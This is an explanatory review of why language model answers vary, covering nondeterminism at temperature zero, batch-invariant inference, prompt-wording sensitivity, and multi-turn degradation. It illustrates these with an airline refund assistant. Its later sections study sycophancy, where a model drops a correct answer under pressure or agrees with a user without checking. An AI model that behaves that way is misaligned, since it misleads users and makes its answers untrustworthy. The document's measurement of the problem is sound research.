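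Nicholson's measure divides the number of distinct answers by the number of runs, so a score of 0.24 can't show that GPT-4o mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, as Nicholson interprets it. A model that never varied would still score 0.03 to 0.05 over 20 or 30 runs. A score of 0.24 over 30 runs means about seven distinct answers, and six of these may have appeared only once. The Llama result is also puzzling, because Nicholson ran that model on a single GPU with fixed seeds and one request at a time, so changes in batch size can't explain why it varied. The study covers two small models, compares only wording, and was published before its data, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that outputs can vary at temperature zero.

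Different wording matters less if the conclusion stays the same. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and others in which extracted answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, were often much more stable than the full text. But in the same work, accuracy on some tasks differed by more than ten percentage points between repeated runs at temperature zero, so the airline can't assume that rounding will change only its assistant's phrasing.

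### Making the arithmetic repeatable

He and his co-authors solved this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. They rewrote the model's three operations that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces at another time. The new version fixes the size of the pieces, so it always makes three of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

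Batch-invariant software is slower. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after the researchers improved the attention step. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. One test produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in ordinary mode, while every test produced only one output in deterministic mode. SGLang's developers still called deterministic mode significantly slower and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

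Operators can now turn on batch invariance in both SGLang and vLLM. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* lists support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. But only whoever runs the server can use this option. If the airline rents its model from a company that leaves the option off, the airline can't get the same guarantee by setting the temperature to zero or sending a seed. Even with the option on, results can differ between chips or software versions.

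### Changes the user cannot see

Even with repeatable arithmetic, answers can differ if the model itself has changed. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider can put a new version behind the same model name without telling its customers. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and promises only "mostly consistent" results when a customer supplies a seed. It also returns a "system fingerprint" to help customers notice changes. If the fingerprint changes between two requests, random sampling may not be the only reason the answers differ.

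The input may also have changed, even if the user typed the same words. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a model's input can include hidden instructions, retrieved documents, earlier conversation and the results of database searches. If the airline updates its refund policy between two identical questions, the assistant should give a different answer. When an assistant takes several actions, each such difference can lead to others and affect how often it completes the whole task.

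The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs them on three families of chips. It aims for the same quality on all of them, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults that affected these services very differently.

From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system sent some ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how traffic was distributed then made the problem much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share of affected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Some users were affected much more often than average, because once a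 request had gone to the wrong server, the system tended to send that user's follow-up requests there too.

Two further faults arose in late August, and neither affected Amazon's or Google's service. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other came from an error in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips. For certain batch sizes, this error could exclude the most probable token, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

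Anthropic's tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users had complained since early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and it has promised to test its live systems continuously. Customers have to rely largely on the company's word for this. Fu and colleagues mention a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but it depends on repeatable outputs.

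### The dispute over deterministic inference

He and his co-authors treat variation at temperature zero as a defect that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues object that forcing a model to give one answer hides its real behavior, because a model assigns probabilities to a range of answers. In the two-token example, the assistant says "yes" to an undue refund 27% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature zero it always says "no", so the airline's tester would never see the problem.

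They report several problems with deterministic output. A model that looks reliable in a single run may fail often when somebody rewords the instructions, and rare but dangerous outputs may appear only after many samples. Developers also lose the benefit of methods such as self-consistency, which need several different attempts at a problem. Finally, an attack phrasing that works once will work every time.

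These are good reasons to judge a model by more than one greedy answer, but most of them don't justify letting the order of addition vary between runs. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. It uses the seed to generate a fixed amount of noise for each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so the same input and seed always give the same answer, and changing the seed can change the answer. A tester could try the refund question with 100 seeds, count the wrong answers and rerun any of them exactly.

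Rounding errors are also a poor guide to a model's range of answers. In the Feynman experiment, the two birthplaces must have had nearly equal probabilities, because rounding changed their order. Yet one appeared 992 times and the other eight. Those counts reflect how often the batch size changed which token ranked first, and are very little help in estimating the two tokens' probabilities. The probabilities can be read directly or estimated by sampling at temperature 1.

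The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, for regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything) and for some audits. But their preferred goal is for the frequencies of different answers to stay stable and reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise. Batch-invariant arithmetic helps with that too. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether batch-invariant arithmetic should be the default, given how much it slows a server down.

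The case for accepting that drawback is strongest in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers and developers adjust its weights according to how well the answers score. The method assumes that the program generating the answers and the program adjusting the weights compute the same probabilities. In one of He's experiments, the probabilities differed slightly, and the model's scores collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, although a statistical correction for the mismatch also worked. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a small Qwen model earned a lower reward over 100 steps when the two programs calculated differently.

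In customer service, identical answers are partly a matter of fairness. Pinhanez and colleagues say that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination and may entitle those customers to compensation. An airline could avoid this by fixing the model's random seed, at least for passengers who type exactly the same words under the same conditions. But if the answer is wrong, all those passengers will get it, and the airline won't see the disagreement between runs that might have alerted it to the mistake.

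## Why reworded prompts get different answers

Passengers rarely ask for a refund in the same words. Each wording gives the model a different string of tokens, which changes the probabilities of the words in its answer. Ideally the conclusion would stay the same. Researchers disagree about how often it changes, partly because they measure prompt sensitivity in different ways.

### Five wordings of the refund question

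Suppose the airline tests its assistant on four passengers whose circumstances differ slightly. All four have already flown, so the correct answer is always no. The airline words each passenger's case in five different ways.

| Wording | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I claim a refund after my flight?" | no | **yes** | no | no | 75% |
| "I've already flown. Can I get my money back?" | no | no | **yes** | no | 75% |
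| "Is a refund possible once I have travelled?" | no | **yes** | no | no | 75% |
| "refund after flight??" | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | 50% |
| "I wish to request reimbursement for a completed journey." | no | no | no | **yes** | 75% |

The worst-prompt score is the accuracy under the least successful wording, here 50%. The spread is the gap between the best and worst wordings, here 25 percentage points. Neither number measures how much the answer varies for each passenger. Only Ana gets the right answer in every wording, so accuracy would be 25% if each passenger happened to choose the worst wording for their own case. It would be 100% if each chose the best.

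Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for tasks in which a model picks one of $C$ possible answers. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of wordings in which the model gives answer $y$ to case $x$. Sensitivity is then

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ln p(y \mid x).$$

Sensitivity is 0 if every wording gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly divided. Ana's case scores 0, the other three score 0.97 each, and the average is 0.73. The airline can calculate sensitivity without knowing the correct answers, but this also means that a model that is always wrong can get a perfect score of 0.

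Errica and colleagues use "consistency" in an unusual sense. They compare different cases that have the same correct answer:

$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\big|.$$

Ben and Cleo score 1 because both get three noes and two yeses. They get them under different wordings, but the formula ignores which wording led to which answer. Ana and Ben score 0.6, and the average over all pairs, including each case paired with itself, is 0.85. Errica and colleagues suggest that when a model is sensitive but consistent in this sense, rewordings probably cause similar mistakes across cases, so a developer should adjust the prompt. That advice would fail here because none of the five wordings works for all four passengers.

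### From formatting to typos

Much of the early work tested small changes to prompt format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), reviews this work before testing remedies. Sclar and others changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions instead. According to Sadrieh, they evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, over 6.5 million instances in all, and found that paraphrases changed the models' rankings as well as their scores.

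Larger models were not necessarily more consistent across prompts. In a study by Cao and others, the scores of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model varied slightly more across prompts than those of the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, about 45 percentage points below its score with its best.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including the 2025 commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered questions from established benchmarks in four ways. They made word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces, put characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, added context such as personas and emotional phrases, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. Another model checked samples of the altered questions, and human experts also checked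 samples of the riskiest changes. These checks found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
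| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For most models, paraphrasing did much less damage than typos. GPT-5 was an exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better at its normal settings. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a model may make questions easier by standardising the language. Passengers who reword a question themselves may cause more trouble.

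Small drops still matter for comparing models, because a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Combining two changes usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on one benchmark by up to about 45%.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance has two parts:

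$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance that comes from the model answering the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. For the refund table these are 0.03 and 0.18, so wording accounts for 86% of the variance. In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones.

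These shares are easy to misread, because a model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, and the last one correctly in half the wordings, would also get a share of about 50%. The shares are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from variation between runs of the same prompt.

### Two weaker studies

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, such as writing code or stories. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 12,000 instructions ten times each, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered them all, and a third, Grok 4 Fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100.

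Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across the eleven versions, and the standard deviation explained 70% of the differences in the average. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but some of it follows from the arithmetic. One bad answer among eleven lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, and an average near 100 leaves little room for variation.

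The study probably also overstates how much harmless rewording matters. Some of the rewrites added irrelevant history or fiction, and others inserted words like "roughly" and "if applicable", which can change what a request means. The judge compared every answer with the original instruction, so it may have marked down reasonable answers to vaguer requests. It was also instructed to use the whole scale and to give subtly different answers different scores, so scores would vary somewhat even among answers of nearly equal quality.

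The evidence from medicine is thinner. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions, replacing medical terms with synonyms or rearranging sentences. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses, which the paper calls the "response rate", fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when terms were replaced and to 94.2% when sentences were rearranged. The paper's conclusion describes a similar fall as a loss of accuracy, but its main results table has no row for accuracy. Some of the substitutions were also poor. One replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

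Alkaeed gives a worrying example in which reordering a prompt changed a diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. But a hospital cannot infer from an example how often this happens, and the models tested are so old that their rates are not a good guide to current models.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

A model can also appear to change its answer when only the format has changed. If a scoring program checks for "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Another common method, likelihood scoring, checks which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write.

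Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such methods create much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They then compared the usual scoring with that of a language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

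On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was only about half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range is probably a mistake.

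Rankings became steadier too. For four open models on the same questions, the average correlation between the rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA includes three commercial models in the judged rankings but not in the others. Four models are also very few for a ranking, since two similar models can easily swap places.

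To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions, each asked in all twelve templates. The human verdicts closely matched the judge's. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right in all twelve templates or wrong in all twelve. The share was 88% on short factual questions but 52% on GPQA.

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is a fair description of the average scores, but on more than a quarter of the questions, the model's answer was right with some templates and wrong with others, even though people had judged the answers by meaning. The 73% also includes questions that the model always got wrong, so it overstates how often a user could rely on the answer.

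Likelihood scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, but in Sadrieh's tests it made models look steadier. The correct option only had to remain slightly more likely than the others, while the text a model would actually write could change a lot. Sadrieh preferred Rouge-L, which measures how much of the generated answer matches the word sequence of a reference answer. But Rouge-L can penalise the harmless differences in phrasing that Hua and colleagues complain about. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show which scoring method distorts results more.

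The artifact objection is therefore strongest against claims that paraphrasing instructions causes huge swings in a model's average score. Romanou and colleagues found small drops from paraphrases, which mostly supports the objection. It explains less about typos, because they change the question itself. However, answers in the wrong format may also account for some of the 21.6 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost to padding.

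### When two answers are equivalent

Judging an answer by its meaning is fairly easy when there is a written correct answer to compare it with, but it is harder to decide whether two free-text answers are equivalent. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) counts answers as equivalent if they are identical or "sufficiently similar" in meaning, a definition that leaves open how similar they must be.

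Their program compares text rather than meaning. One of its four measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of different words in both. Another, based on Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character edits that turn one answer into the other. Take these three replies:

- "You can claim a refund after your flight."
- "You cannot claim a refund after your flight."
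- "No, refunds are only available before departure."

Measures of text similarity group these replies differently than any passenger would. The first two replies contradict each other but share seven of nine words, for a Jaccard index of 78%. They differ by only three inserted letters, so by edit distance they are about 93% similar. The last two replies mean the same thing to a passenger who has already flown, but they share no words, so their Jaccard index is 0.

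Whether a model counts as consistent also depends on the threshold. Patwardhan and colleagues tested models on 40 cybersecurity interview questions and called a model consistent if enough pairs of its answers passed on at least 80% of the questions. At the lowest thresholds, most models passed on the factual questions when a pair had to satisfy up to three of the four measures, but none did when it had to satisfy all four. At the highest thresholds, no model passed at all. Which of two OpenAI models gave more similar answers also depended on the measure. GPT-4o mini scored higher on the two measures that take word order into account, and GPT-3.5 scored higher on the two that do not.

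Many researchers instead use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Embeddings can recognise synonyms, but Alkaeed warns that they often miss negation, timing and the stage of a disease. A model could therefore reverse its medical advice and still be rated as stable.

A language model acting as judge can catch these differences, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with judges from two companies. But the judge needs a clear criterion. The airline could count two replies as equivalent if they give the passenger the same entitlement under the same conditions. "No" and "No, but you can appeal" would then differ, even though both answer the question correctly. The airline should also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, since a judge that agrees with human markers on exam answers may not agree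 with people on refund policies.

### Why wording matters to a model

Some wordings are closer to a model's training text than others. McCoy and others, cited by Errica and colleagues, found that accuracy depends on how probable the prompt and the correct answer are. This fits with training that rewards a model for predicting common text. Models can also be biased towards particular answers regardless of the question, such as a common word, the label of the most recent example in the prompt, or a particular option letter. A change in format can strengthen or weaken these biases.

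Models may internally group prompts more by wording than by meaning. Sadrieh cites evidence for this from Aissi and others, and also offers an explanation based on training. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how much to raise or lower each weight. When Sadrieh trained a small Llama model on several wordings of the same examples, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions for 57% of the weights. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the network's early layers, perhaps because later layers depend less on a prompt's exact wording.

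Sadrieh also measured how much the best wording depends on the example. The measure divides the spread between wordings over a whole dataset by the average spread for single examples, then subtracts the result from 1. For the refund table it is $1 - 25/75$, or 67%, and across eleven test datasets the average was 54%. Because the best wording often changes with the example, sensitivity is hard to remove by searching for one good prompt.

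However, some answers change because the prompt is ambiguous, which is not the model's fault. Xie and colleagues give the example of "Check the inputs", which could mean checking data types or whether the values make sense. If a small change in wording makes a model switch between reasonable interpretations, a better model might ask which one the user meant.

### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

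Calibration can correct a model's bias towards certain answers with little computation. A developer submits an empty question such as "N/A", sees which answers the model gives higher probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities to compensate. The developer needs access to these probabilities and has to repeat the process for each setting. Calibration also doesn't help when the model misinterprets a particular question.

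Another option is to search for a better prompt, but the search takes many test runs and must start again when the task changes. Asking a model to choose the prompt is unreliable because, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can write variations of a prompt but cannot tell which will work best. Adding examples to the prompt has mixed effects. In Errica and colleagues' tests, one example for each possible answer cut Llama 3's sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.05 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a task of classifying scientific texts, it raised the sensitivity of another model, Mixtral, from 0.11 to 0.14.

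The airline controls its own instructions but not how passengers word their questions. It could extend self-consistency to rewordings by having the assistant answer several versions of each question and keep the most common answer. In the refund table, this gives all four passengers the correct answer, but it costs five times as much and would not fix mistakes that most wordings produce.

Letting a model reason before it answers does little to protect it from small changes in a prompt. In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without reasoning.

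Xie and colleagues built an agent that rewrites a request with technical terms and explicit instructions before the model sees it. On coding tasks, this cut the standard deviation of the judge's scores from 13.0 to 7.7 and raised the average from 77 to 83. In creative writing, it halved the standard deviation but lowered the average from 79 to 73, and medical answers also got slightly worse. The agent gets some of this stability by making decisions for the user. In one example, it turned a request for a function that sorts a list into one for QuickSort, a specific sorting method. An airline that used such an agent would have to make sure it didn't also add details to a passenger's claim.

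### Training on many wordings

None of these remedies changes the model's weights, so the sensitivity returns when a developer stops using them. Sadrieh compared several training methods, which do change the weights, on four small Llama and Qwen models. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets, with several human-written templates for most tasks, and tested them on 11 datasets with tasks that were not in the training data.

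The simplest method, shuffling all the wordings into the training data, gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. Two more complex methods add a penalty when a model treats equivalent prompts differently. The first penalises differences in the model's output probabilities. It did best on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. The second pulls the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together. It was more dependable than the first but rarely beat shuffling.

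Sadrieh's own methods deal with the conflicting gradients directly. One of them, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each wording and discards the 20% of its values closest to zero. For each weight, it then checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size, and averages only the values with that sign. On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation in scores across wordings of the same question. It somewhat reduced accuracy on the small Llama model, and it needs enough memory to store a gradient for each wording. The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

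Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the small Llama model had been especially erratic after ordinary shuffled training. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way in every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. None of the methods removed the gap between the best and worst templates, which was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. An airline that rents its model has to rely on the provider's training and test the wordings its own passengers use, including typos.

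## How answers change under pushback and false premises

A passenger asks an airline's assistant whether she can claim a refund after her flight, and it correctly answers no. She replies, "Are you sure?" Unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, she has broken no rule and isn't seeking forbidden output. If the assistant now says yes, it is showing sycophancy, because it has changed a correct answer only because she expressed doubt.

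A model should give the same answer to a reworded question, but a user who challenges an answer may give a good reason to change it. This makes a changed answer harder to judge after a challenge than after a rewording.

### When an answer should change

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as an idealised standard for how far new information should move a belief. If $E$ is the passenger's reply, the rule gives the new odds that the assistant's answer is wrong:

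$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)}{P(\text{right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}{P(E \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of its answer, and passengers object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection then doubles the odds of a mistake, and the assistant's confidence should fall from 90% to about 82%. It might check the rule again, but it should still say no. Suppose the passenger instead produces a new page from the airline's website that allows late claims. If she is 50 times as likely to have such a page when the assistant is wrong as when it is right, its confidence should fall from 90% to about 15%, and it should change its answer.

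On this view, a sycophantic model moves towards the user's belief more than the evidence justifies. Nobody knows the exact probabilities in a real conversation, so it is hard to say exactly where sycophancy begins. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) can count a correct answer as sycophantic. For example, if a passenger says she assumes she can't get a refund and the assistant agrees without checking, it has given up its independent judgement even if the answer is right.

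A test that counts every change of answer as a failure would give a perfect score to a program that always repeats its first answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticises two existing tests, SycEval and SYCON Bench, for failing to separate justified changes from giving in to pressure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires a model's answers to stay the same when somebody adds pressure and to respond when the evidence changes.

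*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests both properties by adding pressure, information or both to a question the model already answers correctly. For the refund question, the four versions might look like this.

| What the assistant receives | Answer the test expects |
|---|---|
| The question alone | No refund |
| The question, and the passenger insists that she has 90 days | No refund |
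| The question, and a policy page that allows 30 days | Yes, within 30 days |
| The question, the policy page, and the passenger insists on 90 days | Yes, within 30 days |

In the last version, the correct answer is "30 days". Answering "90 days" is sycophantic, and answering "no" is stubborn. A model can't score well by always giving in or never giving in.

One weakness of the design is that the added information is deliberately false, so a model with a perfect score would presumably also accept a forged policy page. The test also leaves out questions that the model first gets wrong, where a challenge might help. The definition in *Pressure, What Pressure?* treats a claim of authority as pure pressure that should change nothing, but under Bayes' rule an expert's disagreement is some evidence, even if the model can't verify that the user is an expert.

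### Eight challenges to a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measured how long models keep a correct answer under repeated pressure. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was right, then sent up to eight follow-ups, for a total of 36,951 turns.

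One follow-up was "Are you sure?" In others, the user flatly disagreed, insulted the model, said they felt misled, claimed expertise or claimed that most people disagreed. In the remaining two, the user named a specific wrong answer, either suggesting it or pretending to agree with the model that it was right. None of the messages gave a reason, so a model that abandoned its correct answer was responding to pressure alone.

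The researchers analysed the results with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here an answer "survives" until the model first gets the question wrong. The hazard $h(u)$ is the risk of this happening at turn $u$ if it hasn't happened before. The chance that the answer lasts beyond turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(u)\big).$$

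With a constant hazard of 10% per follow-up, an answer has a 43% chance of lasting through all eight. Unlike a single failure rate, the method distinguishes a model that changes its answer at the first follow-up from one that changes it only at the eighth. It can also use conversations that end without a failure, since they show that the answer lasted at least eight follow-ups.

Li and colleagues found that the risk rose sharply when a user's message differed greatly in meaning from the previous one, as measured by embeddings. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in this distance multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. However, the messages came from eight templates, so the distance depends heavily on the order of the templates. A large distance may partly indicate that the user has just named a wrong answer.

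More surprisingly, they found that greater total distance over a conversation seemed to protect the answer. It was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, which they attribute to models adapting. Some of this is probably built into the measure, because longer conversations accumulate more distance. A conversation that fails at the second follow-up contains only one jump, while one that reaches the eighth contains seven. A separate turn-by-turn comparison of conversations also found a protective effect. But the paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated distance as the high-risk group, with a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, and doesn't explain the contradiction.

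They also built a warning system that estimates the risk of a failure within the next two turns. In a test on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed, it gave a warning before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, and a false alarm in 19% of the other conversations. About 87% of the conversations with a warning therefore failed, but that figure depends on how common failures are. If only 5% of an airline's conversations failed, and the system detected failures and gave false alarms at the same rates, about five in six warnings would be false alarms.

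The 63% failure rate in this test is also a poor guide to current models, since the nine models tested date from 2024 and 2025. And because every message pushed back without offering a good reason, the study doesn't distinguish a model that changes its answer only when given one from a model that never changes its answer.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

A model can also fail by holding on to an earlier answer when the user has supplied new information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The complete question includes all these facts. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one message at a time. A model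 that hasn't yet been told about the melting might answer three hours, and would then have to correct this to five when the user mentions it.

The researchers split 600 requests in this way, covering programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. Another language model simulated the user. They tested 15 models and ran every request ten times in each format. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the request arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93 to 46 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on arithmetic. Putting all the pieces into a single message as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

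To find out whether models had lost ability or reliability, Laban and colleagues compared good and bad runs of the same request. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, which is close to the model's best performance, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

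Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but good and bad runs of the same split request were about 50 points apart.

These measures probably understate the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either right (100) or wrong (0). With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, a request that succeeds eight times and one that succeeds twice both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model's success rate could therefore fall from 80% to 20% without changing either measure.

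Setting a model's temperature to zero, which removes the random draw from its answers, doesn't make it reliable over a conversation. When GPT-4o received the whole request at once, this setting reduced its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the request arrived in pieces and the simulated user still varied its wording, unreliability fell only from 41 to 32. With the simulated user's temperature also at zero, it stayed around 30. Any small remaining difference can change the model's first attempt, and the rest of the conversation builds on that attempt.

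Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and rely too much on their earlier attempts. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the model itself. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to ambiguous requests, and reports that rewriting them as explicit, self-contained instructions improves performance and reliability. *MAIGO* (2026) treats the model's earlier replies as the main source of error and trains the model to be less affected by them.

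One of Laban's experiments supports the second explanation. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when one message contained the whole request and 59 when the request was split across several messages. When the user ended the split conversation by restating every piece, it scored 77. Ambiguity can't easily explain the remaining 14-point gap, since the last message left nothing out, but the model's earlier replies could. Under either explanation, a user whose conversation has gone wrong should start a new one with all the requirements in a single message.

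When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The headline gives 33% as a maximum, but the comparison with the earlier average suggests that it is also an average. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer, as an airline's assistant normally would. The study split 750 questions, each requiring several facts, across several messages, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and several search methods. When the search used all the user's messages so far, scores fell by 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest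 whether or not the questions were split, but still lost 5.4 points on average. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

These results support Laban's explanation less than they first appear to. Averaged over the seven search methods, scores fell by about 5.8 points when the question was reworded as a list of clues, then recovered 0.6 points when the clues were spread over several messages. The extra messages gave the system more chances to search, and the researchers counted the best answer in each conversation. But even when the system had found every relevant passage in both formats, it scored 11.6 points lower with the split question. Handa and Azad conclude that some systems fail to find the evidence while others fail to combine it.

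Models also seem to struggle with real follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. *ThReadMed-QA* doesn't test the same questions as single messages, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the conversation and how much from harder follow-ups.

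### Falsehoods built into the question

A passenger might ask, "Since I have 90 days after my flight to claim a refund, which form do I need?" She is assuming a false rule rather than disputing an earlier answer, since the assistant hasn't given one yet. A helpful assistant should correct her before it discusses forms.

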